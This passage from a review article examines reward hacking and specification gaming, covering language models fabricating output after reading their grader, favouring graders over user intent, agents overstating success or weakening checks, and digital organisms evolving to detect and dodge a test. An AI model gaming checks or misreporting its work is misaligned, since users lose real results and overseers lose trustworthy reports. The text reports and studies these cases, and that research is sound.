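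Task difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. A stronger model can find more exploits, but it also solves more tasks without them. In an invented example, a weak model can't solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly and finds exploits for a fifth of those, or 12. A stronger model can't solve only 20 honestly but finds exploits for three-fifths of them, which is also 12. If the tasks were harder and the stronger model failed 50, it would exploit 30. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

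Models of similar ability can also differ in how readily they exploit flawed tests. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to produce reward hacking and found it surprisingly difficult. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check. A second, secure check shows whether a program that passes the first one works. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the exploitable checks. The models learned to use exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. Even the slow increase was partly spurious, because some of the programs counted as exploits were genuine but faulty solutions that the exploitable check had let through.

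The group then trained larger models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used about 25 percent and Qwen less than 5 percent.

Rogero calls it "almost tautologically true" that training on successful cheating strengthens the tendency to cheat. But as EleutherAI's difficulty shows, reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the model has tried it, so a faulty test may do little harm to a model that rarely looks for the fault. EleutherAI trained fairly small models on a limited budget, though, and developers who train much larger models for much longer give them many more chances to find the fault.

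### What the models knew

The agent steering the boat received only screen pixels and a score, with nothing to indicate that the game was a race. A language model gets its request in plain words and can often explain what the user wants. Even so, in one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the program that would check its work, and made up a summary in the right format.

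Rogero describes an experiment that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, ran on o3. They taught the model that the grading program rewarded something different from what its users and developers wanted, then observed which it followed. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as its training went on.

A model's written reasoning can also be evidence of gaming, as when some OpenAI models wrote during training that they would "hack" or "fudge" a task. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that when a model had to reason in writing to make use of a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to notice. Written reasoning is therefore fairly good evidence about complicated exploits, but a simple one may leave no trace in it. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes,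 but many of these rationales presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a model can know how the grader works without regarding what it does as cheating.

When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues forbade the exploit they were measuring, rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but less in the programming settings. The researchers point out that real users would not know which exploits to forbid, which is the familiar objection to closing loopholes one by one.

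These cases weaken the idea that machines game objectives because people can't put what they want into words. If a model can state the intended outcome and still works to satisfy the test, explaining the intention further may not be enough. Training rewards still matter because they can teach the habit. Anthropic attributed some of Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code for particular test cases to training that had rewarded it. Better tests would have removed that reward, and human reviewers might have too. Anthropic also found that models which learned to reward hack became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety research. Rogero reports that later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

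### How far to trust the studies

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies for *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* on whether each measured what it claimed to, covered the whole behaviour, and had findings that would hold outside the experiment. For reward hacking, they graded two studies and called the evidence "weakly plausible", which is a rating of its quality, not an estimate of probability.

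In one of the two studies, Bondarenko and colleagues tested reasoning models at chess. In the other, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1 percent of cases, without having been taught to. Uuk and colleagues accept that models can behave this way, but doubt whether the experiments show that they would do so in ordinary conditions, without special training or prompting.

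Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so the grade does not cover the eight settings or EleutherAI's experiments. They also mostly excluded blog posts, where METR publishes much of its work. The eight settings would probably do better on coverage because they include several models and many kinds of task, but the situations are invented, and outputs from a few models mentioned that they might be in a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some instructions may have been ambiguous, although at least one model rarely cheated in most settings, which suggests the intended behaviour was clear enough.

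The closest thing to evidence from ordinary use comes from Transluce, a research group that examined records of real programming sessions in August 2026. Rogero reports that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and that nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. But claiming to have finished a task is different from gaming a test, so even this figure does not measure how often agents in ordinary use pass the tests without doing what the user asked.

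## Experiments that measure how written rewards fail

In most of the listed cases, a reward failed unexpectedly while researchers were working on something else. Osei, whose simulated robot hid dirt under a rug, still described the evidence in 2026 as "largely observational". But some groups have studied faulty rewards on purpose. They have trained agents on rewards they knew to be wrong, watched experts write rewards, or checked rewards that experts had published.

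### Nine faulty rewards and stronger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt asked whether a faulty reward does more harm as agents become more capable. They used four simulated tasks: steering a few self-driving cars in traffic, setting the level of restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They chose a true reward for each task and wrote nine proxies in total, each differing from the true reward in a known way. They trained agents on the proxies and used the true rewards only to evaluate the agents.

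The team varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Larger agents did worse on the true reward | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
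| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

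Four of the proxies rewarded the right things in the wrong proportions, and only one of these did harm as agents grew. The other five measured something different, or measured the right thing in too small an area, and four of them did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. The Riverraid proxy that neglected smooth movement was harmless as agents grew, but when the team trained agents on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Nor can five failures in nine be used to estimate how often people's rewards fail, because the team made all nine proxies faulty on purpose.

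The clearest case is a self-driving car on a ramp, waiting to join a highway with human drivers. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers a little, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 20 cars on the highway drive at 100 km/h if nobody joins them and at 90 km/h if the car merges. Merging gives all 21 cars an average of 90. Stopping gives 20 cars at 100 and one at 0, an average of 95.2, so the proxy is higher. With N cars on the highway, stopping pays whenever

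100N / (N + 1) > 90

which means whenever N is more than 9. On a quieter road the same formula would reward merging. Now suppose that everyone has 10 km to go. If the car merges, the 21 journeys take 140 minutes in total. If it stops, the other 20 take 120 minutes, so the total is worse once the car on the ramp has waited for more than 20.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later used the same traffic simulator to measure how badly agents perform when trained on a proxy reward. The true reward was negative total commuting time, so scores closer to zero are better. Cars that imitated human drivers scored −2,280. Agents trained on average speed scored −57,380, about 25 times as bad as the imitators, and agents trained on the true reward scored −930.

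The best of these agents also trained on a written formula. In all four of Pan and colleagues' tasks, somebody had written the true reward as well as the proxies, so the experiments show how much harm a wrong formula can do, but not that people can't write the right one. A city may still have to use a proxy because it can't afford to monitor every road. A reward model given only the same speed readings would lack the same information.

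The abrupt changes are more worrying for people who rely on repairing rewards by hand. A designer who tested the average-speed reward on a small network would see the car merge and approve it. Designers would have to check the reward again after every increase in capability, and earlier results would give little warning of failure. Pan and colleagues also tried to automate the check by comparing each new policy with one that people already trusted. Each of their detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tests, where guessing scores 50 percent.

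Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the epidemic task, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did badly because the true reward also counted the political damage from acting before the public could see the danger. In the diabetes task, larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. At the team's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger agents' treatment cost more than it saved, but many patients would still want it. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of simulator, but they made health the true objective and used a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin.

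### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The team then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour each to train an agent. More than half were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates.

The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to keep the agent free of hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

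A correct reward is easy to find. It gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 percent of the participants added shaping, and 16 of the 30 submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most of these faults did not show up in the easiest arrangement, where 25 of the 30 rewards were correct.

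One participant ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number to match: −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for only thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, and 1 for neither. The best policy under the resulting reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever.

To see why, suppose the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns after ten steps, which is the average. An agent that walks to the food and back earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, 1 for a single meal and −1 for each of the nine thirsty steps back, or −5.3 in all. If it keeps drinking for the same 19 steps, it earns about 5.7. The participant had rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, which it could manage without ever eating.

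In the interviews, 83 percent of participants ranked conditions this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. The bicycle and the soccer robot went wrong for the same reason, and potential-based shaping would have let participants reward drinking without this risk. Because the goal they received was already a usable reward, the study is good evidence that trained people write bad shaping rewards even when they don't need any, but weak evidence that they cannot specify a goal.

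Booth and colleagues also examined whether people fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest arrangement. The researchers retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the discarded reward kept the agent free of hunger for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the final one.

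That measure finds overfitting rather easily. A person who had discarded three rewards faced nine comparisons, and losing any one of them by four steps out of 200 was enough to count as overfitting. A larger experiment without human participants is more convincing. The team trained agents on 5,196 rewards, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did each time. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward that works for its designer may therefore fail for a colleague who changes one setting, although all of these results come from a single toy task.

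Three members of that team had earlier checked rewards that experts had published. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. At least 13 used shaping, such as a reward for keeping to the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. For nine papers, the reviewers could compare the total reward for driving halfway to the destination and crashing with the total for never leaving the parking space. In seven, the car earned more by crashing.

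They also worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If a safe arrival earns 100, a crash earns −100 and staying parked earns 0, a car that crashes on half its trips averages 0, the same as a parked car. With 10 km trips and crashes halfway, that is one crash every 15 km. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to make the penalty about 100,000 times the reward for arriving.

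Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where nobody expects real-world caution. Very large crash penalties cause trouble too, because a car that crashes constantly early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

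Yet they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained agents' behaviour. They think this may be because the designers had already caught such loopholes by trial and error. All eight teams that described their methods had used it. A reward can also rank two bad outcomes wrongly without doing much harm. As long as a safe arrival earns more than a crash, an agent that can arrive safely has a reason to do so. The wrong ranking matters when the agent has to choose between a dangerous trip and no trip.

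Knox and colleagues found these faults with simple arithmetic, without training an agent. People can run the same comparison on a learned reward by giving it records of the two journeys.

### A theorem about every proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

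Their main theorem covers stochastic policies, which choose between actions at random with fixed probabilities. In the abstract's shorter version, two rewards are unhackable over all such policies only if one of them is constant, so that every policy earns the same. The full theorem also allows two rewards that put all the policies in the same order. Potential-based shaping is an example, since it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

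A single choice between two actions shows all the possibilities. A robot cleans a room with probability p and otherwise rests. The true reward is 1 for cleaning and 0 for resting, so its average is p. A proxy that pays *a* for cleaning and *b* for resting has the average

b + (a − b)p

If *a* is larger than *b*, both averages rise with *p*, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If *a* equals *b*, the proxy is constant. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the proxy rises as the true reward falls, and the pair is hackable.

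With only one such choice, a proxy is safe as long as it increases when the true reward does, but this can fail with two choices. For example, the robot might clean a first room with probability p and a second with probability q. The true reward is p + q, but the designer gives the first room slightly too much weight and writes 2p + q.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean neither room | 0 | 0 |
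| Clean only the second | 1 | 1 |
| Clean only the first | 2 | 1 |
| Clean both | 3 | 2 |
| First room 40% of the time, second always | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The proxy never reverses the true order of the first four policies, which involve no chance. The fifth policy earns less proxy reward but more true reward than cleaning only the first room, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. Small changes to a policy can also move the two rewards in opposite directions. From most starting points, raising p by 0.1 and lowering q by 0.15 adds 0.05 to the proxy reward and subtracts 0.05 from the true reward.

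The general proof relies on the same geometry. Average reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Unless the proxy and the true reward increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward, or only policies that rarely act at random, doesn't prevent this. If the designer limits the agent to a finite list of policies, however, there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

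The theorem is about the worst case. In the two-room example, cleaning both rooms every time is the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that fully optimised the faulty proxy would do what the designer wanted. The proxy still counts as hackable because some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, whether or not training would make that change and however small the loss. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy for washing dishes could count as hackable because a policy that scored poorly on it would do great good elsewhere, such as solving climate change.

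The proof applies to learned proxies as well as hand-written ones. To be unhackable, a reward model fitted to a million human comparisons would also have to rank every policy exactly as the true objective does, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". If the theorem counts against written formulas, it therefore counts against reward models too. The remedies they discuss are to restrict the policies the agent can use, to limit how hard it optimises, or to stop relying on reward maximisation.

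### Proxies that suit ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that realistic proxies could meet. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations and actions that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, optimising the two-room proxy is not reward hacking, because the policy that earns the most proxy reward also earns the most true reward.

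Average speed is a proper proxy in this sense, since faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when people are driving. This no longer holds when cars stop on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and goal over whole runs by their own agents and found it was negative for average speed. It was positive in most of their other cases, but some agents still gamed the reward. A designer who checks a proxy against familiar behaviour may therefore be right about that behaviour and still choose a bad target for training.

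The definition also covers learned rewards, since a reward model that predicts judgements well for a language model's usual answers is a correlated proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one, using a larger reward model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. Training on the proxy without restraint lowered the language model's true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

From the definition they derived a guarantee:

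true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the base policy's rewards, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is zero when the new policy reaches the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the base policy does, and it grows as the two differ. Suppose r is 0.8, which makes √(1 − r²) equal to 0.6. If the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. If the new policy has to differ more from the base policy to achieve the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, which doesn't rule out a loss.

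The team therefore trained agents on the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the traffic task, this raised the score from −2,280 to −1,150, about 84 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. For the language model, the method scored 16.94, slightly better than the 16.81 achieved with the usual penalty.

The usual penalty compares only the actions an agent chooses, not the situations they lead to. In the diabetes task, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many hours it can push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions alone did not improve on the base policy in this task, while penalties that also accounted for blood sugar levels did.

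These scores are for the best of several penalty strengths, which the team could identify because it had the true reward. Designers who need a proxy usually lack the true reward. The penalty also discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, so it would discourage a good surprise such as Move 37 as well as a bad one such as a car parked on a ramp. But it doesn't require a list of loopholes, and it applies in the same way to written and learned rewards.

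Osei's penalty for the cleaning robot depended on knowing the loopholes, but it allowed Osei to prove that the rise in the sensor's score equals the dirt delivered, plus the dirt covered, plus any dirt the robot still holds at the end. A hard limit on covered and held dirt would therefore guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given score.

### Rewards written by language models

Booth's participants tried about four rewards each, but a language model can write hundreds. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and *Eureka* trained an agent on each. It kept the reward whose agent did best on a separate measure of the task, showed GPT-4 how each part of that reward had changed during training, and asked for 16 new versions. Each run had five rounds, and five separate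 runs allowed for up to 400 candidates per task.

The team compared Eureka's rewards with ones written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. It reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed the experts' on 83 percent of 29 robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent. The 83 percent seems to include ties, because the detailed results describe Eureka as equal or better on 24 of the 29. This is still a strong result for written rewards, especially since the team used training settings tuned for the experts' rewards. Eureka also produced a reward that, with training in stages, taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, which the team says nobody had managed with a manually designed reward.

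Some of Eureka's best rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter for a task but worse at combining them into a reward. When they started Eureka from an expert's reward, it improved on that reward in every task they tried.

But a person still had to supply the measure used to choose among the candidates. This was success or failure for the two-handed tasks and forward speed for a four-legged robot called Ant. Eureka therefore automates the step of turning a known goal into a reward an agent can learn from, which is the work Irpan found unsatisfying. If the measure is wrong, a better search makes the result worse. In the traffic task, for example, if the measure were average speed, Eureka would probably favour rewards that kept the car on the ramp.

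Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure "may not fully align with human intent", and they tried replacing it with human comments. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what should change, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward accordingly. Twenty people later compared videos, and a large majority preferred this runner to the faster one trained on Eureka's original best reward. So designers can use human judgement without fitting a reward model.

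Eureka has had many successors. *MLREF* (2026), a method for reusing parts of rewards, cites several from 2025, including R\*, which evolves a reward's structure and then adjusts its parameters. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree instead of a series of rounds. *RDA* (2026) has the model look at the agent's behaviour to work out what went wrong, whereas in Eureka the model sees only numbers. This is closer to the approach of the designers of the robot arm and the jumping creatures, who watched the results.

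In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the work of writing rewards among three roles: one proposes unusual rewards, one makes cautious repairs, and one combines the best rewards so far. They compared several methods, all using the same language model, on six robot tasks. They used a scale on which a sparse reward scores 0 and the experts' reward scores 1.

| Who or what wrote the reward | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
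|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The last column, calculated from the team's results for each task, leaves out the task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The experts' reward did so badly on that task that any method that solved it got an enormous score. On the other five tasks, R²E's advantage over the experts is smaller but still clear. It beat them on all five, though only barely on one. Eureka fell below the experts on two. As in the original experiment, each method chose its rewards using a measure that people had supplied.

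In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to train four robots on 19 tasks, including various walks and a gorilla-like robot's handstand, and had 57 people rate the results. Agents whose rewards the model had revised in the style of Eureka got an average rating of 2.10. The average rose to 3.60 when the model first designed an example of the movement and rewarded the agent for following it, and to 3.97 when the model could also revise the example after seeing the agent try. All three versions used written rewards, but for movements like these it helped to also show the agent an example, and to change the example when the robot could not follow it.

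## What the collections can and cannot show

Unlike the researchers who deliberately tested reward functions, the collectors did not know how many reward functions had worked. Their lists can still show what kinds of failure happen.

### Sorting the 62 cases

*Specification Gaming Examples*, the 62-entry copy of Krakovna's list, has no column for where each objective came from. Its newest case dates from 2021. The table below sorts the entries by what was at fault. An entry goes in the top row if the behaviour would not have earned a high score if the simulator, game or test had worked as its designers believed it did. In nearly all the others, the objective itself was at fault.

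| What was at fault | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator, game or test set-up | 27 | Twitching swimmers, aircraft landing, box surfing |
| An objective written for a learning system | 11 | Bicycle, soccer robot, Lego brick |
| An adopted score | 8 | CoastRunners, pinball |
| A learned reward or a human judge | 7 | Robot hand, goal pictures |
| A fitness function written for evolution | 6 | Falling towers, the sorting program's empty list |
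| An objective inferred from a recording of human play | 2 | Tetris paused forever |
| A networking bug, with no learning involved | 1 | Elite Dangerous superweapons |

In 17 entries, a little over a quarter of the list, the fault was in an objective that someone had written for the task. These entries bear most directly on the claim that experts cannot write a safe objective. In one, a simulated robot that was meant to flip pancakes threw them as high as it could, to keep them off the ground longer. In another, a four-legged robot that had to walk with a ball on its back dropped the ball into a leg joint and wriggled along without letting it touch the floor.

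Some entries could be classified differently. A robot arm that was meant to slide a block across a table moved the table instead. This is listed above as a bad reward because the reward depended only on where the block ended up, but a designer who had meant to fix the table in place would call it a simulator error. The evolved radio had both kinds of fault. The simulated human body that learned to run by hopping may not be an example of failure, unless the designers wanted a natural gait.

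The count of learned rewards is just as uncertain. In one of the seven entries, a programming mistake reversed the sign of a reward based on human preferences, and a language model produced obscene text. No agent found a loophole there, so a stricter count would be six. A looser count would reach 12 by adding the Doom agent that exploited a learned imitation of its game, a similar entry about planning programs, and three entries for PlayFun, Tom Murphy's game-playing program. Murphy derived PlayFun's objective from a recording of a person playing, by finding numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise. One of the three PlayFun entries is in the top row, because the program used a bug to make an opposing hockey player vanish.

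The result also depends on what counts as a specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment, which would group the top row with the written objectives, for a total of 44. But reward models would not have corrected most of those environments.

A newer copy of the list has the misleading title *Goal Misgeneralisation*. It drops two entries and adds nine, most of them about language models, for a total of 69. Several of the additions fit the definition poorly. One describes Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening a user and lists the misspecified goal as producing the most likely next word. The threat was unwanted, but the entry offers no evidence that the chatbot scored well on any measure by making it.

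### How a question became a fact

This sorting relies on short descriptions, which can change as people repeat them. The extreme case is the story of an army neural network that supposedly learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen traces the story to an unanswered question.

In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier, where the speaker described a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, because the weather had differed between the pictures with tanks and those without. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen thinks the network was probably one that Kanal and Randall described in a 1964 paper, which suggests that brightness was not the explanation. The Army then classified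 the work, so the researchers published nothing more that could have stopped the rumour.

Later versions differ in nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the giveaway is cloud, shadow, trees or how the film was developed. One person remembered hearing a version in 1984 that was about pigeons.

Branwen also found a popular article that misreported a real experiment. According to the article, a network meant to distinguish dogs from wolves had accidentally learned to look for snow. The researchers had trained this bad classifier deliberately, to see whether people would notice the fault.

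Krakovna's list is far more reliable than the tank story because readers can trace its entries to a source. About ten of the 62 entries rest on informal sources such as a tweet, a forum comment, a bug report or a video, but most of these came from the person who saw the behaviour. The summaries are less reliable than the sources, as the retellings of the boat and the Lego brick showed. The newer copy adds another mistake by describing creatures in one artificial-life game as eating their young, which happened in a different simulation. The creatures in this game gained energy by suffocating themselves.

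Branwen argues that if biased training data were as serious a problem as people who tell the tank story suggest, they could cite plenty of real disasters instead. Specification gaming easily passes that test, because the list would still contain dozens of documented cases without every doubtful entry.

### The missing totals

Lehman and colleagues called their selection of evolution stories a "greatest hits", and Krakovna accepted only clear hacks. These were sensible choices for a readable collection, but a reward that produced the intended behaviour could not appear on Krakovna's list. Uuk and colleagues saw a similar bias in the studies they graded, which probably over-represented striking findings because null results attract less attention.

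Many failures are missing too. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat a surprise of this kind as an obstacle, so they fix the bug, change the experiment and leave the episode out of the paper. The true number of exploited objectives is therefore much higher than 62, and nobody knows how many objectives worked.

The comparison between 17 failures with written objectives and seven with learned ones means little without knowing how many projects used each kind. If 1,000 projects had used written objectives and 50 had used learned ones, the failure rates would be 1.7 and 14 percent. If 1,000 projects had used each kind, the rates would be 1.7 and 0.7 percent, and learned objectives would look safer. Some people also looked harder for failures than others. Jan Leike, who supplied five of the seven cases with learned objectives, worked on reward models and had good reason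 to watch for exploits.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes what can happen to a field that relies on anecdotes. It compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of language. But researchers were recording the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and after he published, funding for the field collapsed.

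The collectors of specification gaming cases have no complete record like Terrace's. But their cases are easier to judge. Deciding whether the chimpanzee Washoe meant "water bird" takes interpretation, while anyone can read the racing boat's score and watch it go in circles. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a reward can fail in this way. Summerfield and colleagues accept this. They criticize the scheming research, and they cite the large literature on specification gaming as one good reason to take scheming seriously.

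### A reward that worked

The Go program AlphaGo is the best-known example of a simple objective that produced what its designers wanted. Its reward depended only on whether it won. A reward this sparse would have been useless for the Lego arm, but a program that plays copies of itself gets plenty of feedback, because its opponents are as strong as it is and it wins about half its games.

Dharna and colleagues use AlphaGo to show what strong optimisation can do with a well-specified goal. They quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's designers, on its successor, AlphaGo Zero. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some with better ones of its own, which human players now study.

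A reward learned from human judgement might have prevented some of this. AlphaGo played Move 37 on the fifth line of the board, but players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line and never on the fifth. Silver recalls that people thought the operator had made a mistake. Experts comparing short clips of play would probably have rated the move lower. With the written reward, the program could learn that the move helped it win.

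AlphaGo disproves any claim that agents always game a written objective. It is weaker evidence that experts can write one for a messier task, because the rules of Go already define winning, so nobody had to turn a vague goal into a formula. Even a clearly defined objective depends on the rest of the set-up. According to Krakovna's list, a reimplementation of AlphaGo learned to pass forever. According to the newer copy of the list, the game was tic-tac-toe with passing allowed. In Go, two passes in a row end the game and the score is counted. Tic-tac-toe has no such rule, so two programs can avoid losing by passing indefinitely.

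### Fifty loopholes

Krakovna used the list mainly to answer a common response to single cases, that the designer could simply close the loophole. She found that this response becomes much harder to defend when people see fifty cases, because fifty loopholes do not seem obvious in hindsight the way a single one may.

The collected cases span about four decades and many methods, and specialists ran most of the experiments, so carelessness is a poor explanation for all of them. The repairs also have little in common. Sims dealt with falling towers by delaying the start of a measurement, but that would not help anyone train a robot to flip pancakes. Someone who had studied all fifty repairs might still miss the next loophole. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias because people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know what happened.

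In one entry, a designer tried to close a loophole and the organisms evolved a way around the fix. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system pause after every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test, and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves during it, while still copying quickly outside it.

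Ofria randomised the test's inputs so that the organisms could no longer recognise the test. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and they then evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs them half the time has an even chance of looking slow in a single test, and if it survives, it still copies faster than its parent on average.

The list's description ends with the organisms getting past the test, but Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria did find a repair that worked. He tracked copying speed along each family line as the organisms ran and removed any that copied themselves faster than their ancestors, so there was no longer a separate test to get past.

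The list also omits other repairs, including those for the bicycle, the robot arm, Cheney's soft robots, the hiders who ran away, and Sims's creatures that fell, twitched or clapped. Counting Ofria's organisms, researchers overcame the exploit in at least eight entries by revising a formula or an environment. A person who reads fifty exploits without their endings will naturally conclude that closing loopholes does not work. However, the published endings probably overstate how often repairs succeed, because researchers are more likely to write a paper when an experiment eventually works. For example, the physicists whose carbon atoms kept breaking the laws of physics gave up, and Lehman's team learned of it only by asking for stories.

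The argument is further weakened because the collections don't show how many reward functions were written in total. Fifty exploited rewards out of a hundred would be a reason not to trust any written reward, but ordinary testing might handle fifty out of a hundred thousand.

A strong reply from Krakovna's side is that a reward that has worked so far may fail with a better agent. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from NetHack, in which the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down the dungeon. Earlier agents had mostly failed. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained one using a reward model based on a language model's judgments of progress in the game, and it succeeded 40 percent of the time, more often than any earlier agent.

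When the team examined the agent's play, they found that it was staying on the first level and hunting for a yellow mould. Eating the mould made the character hallucinate, so monsters kept changing their appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. None of the earlier methods tested on this task had found the trick, so anyone counting successful rewards before this experiment would have had no reason to suspect the check.

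Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers should not trust a new objective even after extensive testing. They add that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. They don't cite a survey for this, but people who train agents professionally see far more reward functions than any collection lists.

### From loopholes to learned rewards

The argument that people built on the lists has four steps:

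1. Agents often exploit the rewards that people write.
2. Closing the loopholes one at a time does not keep up.
3. Agents exploit learned rewards less, or people can repair learned rewards more easily.
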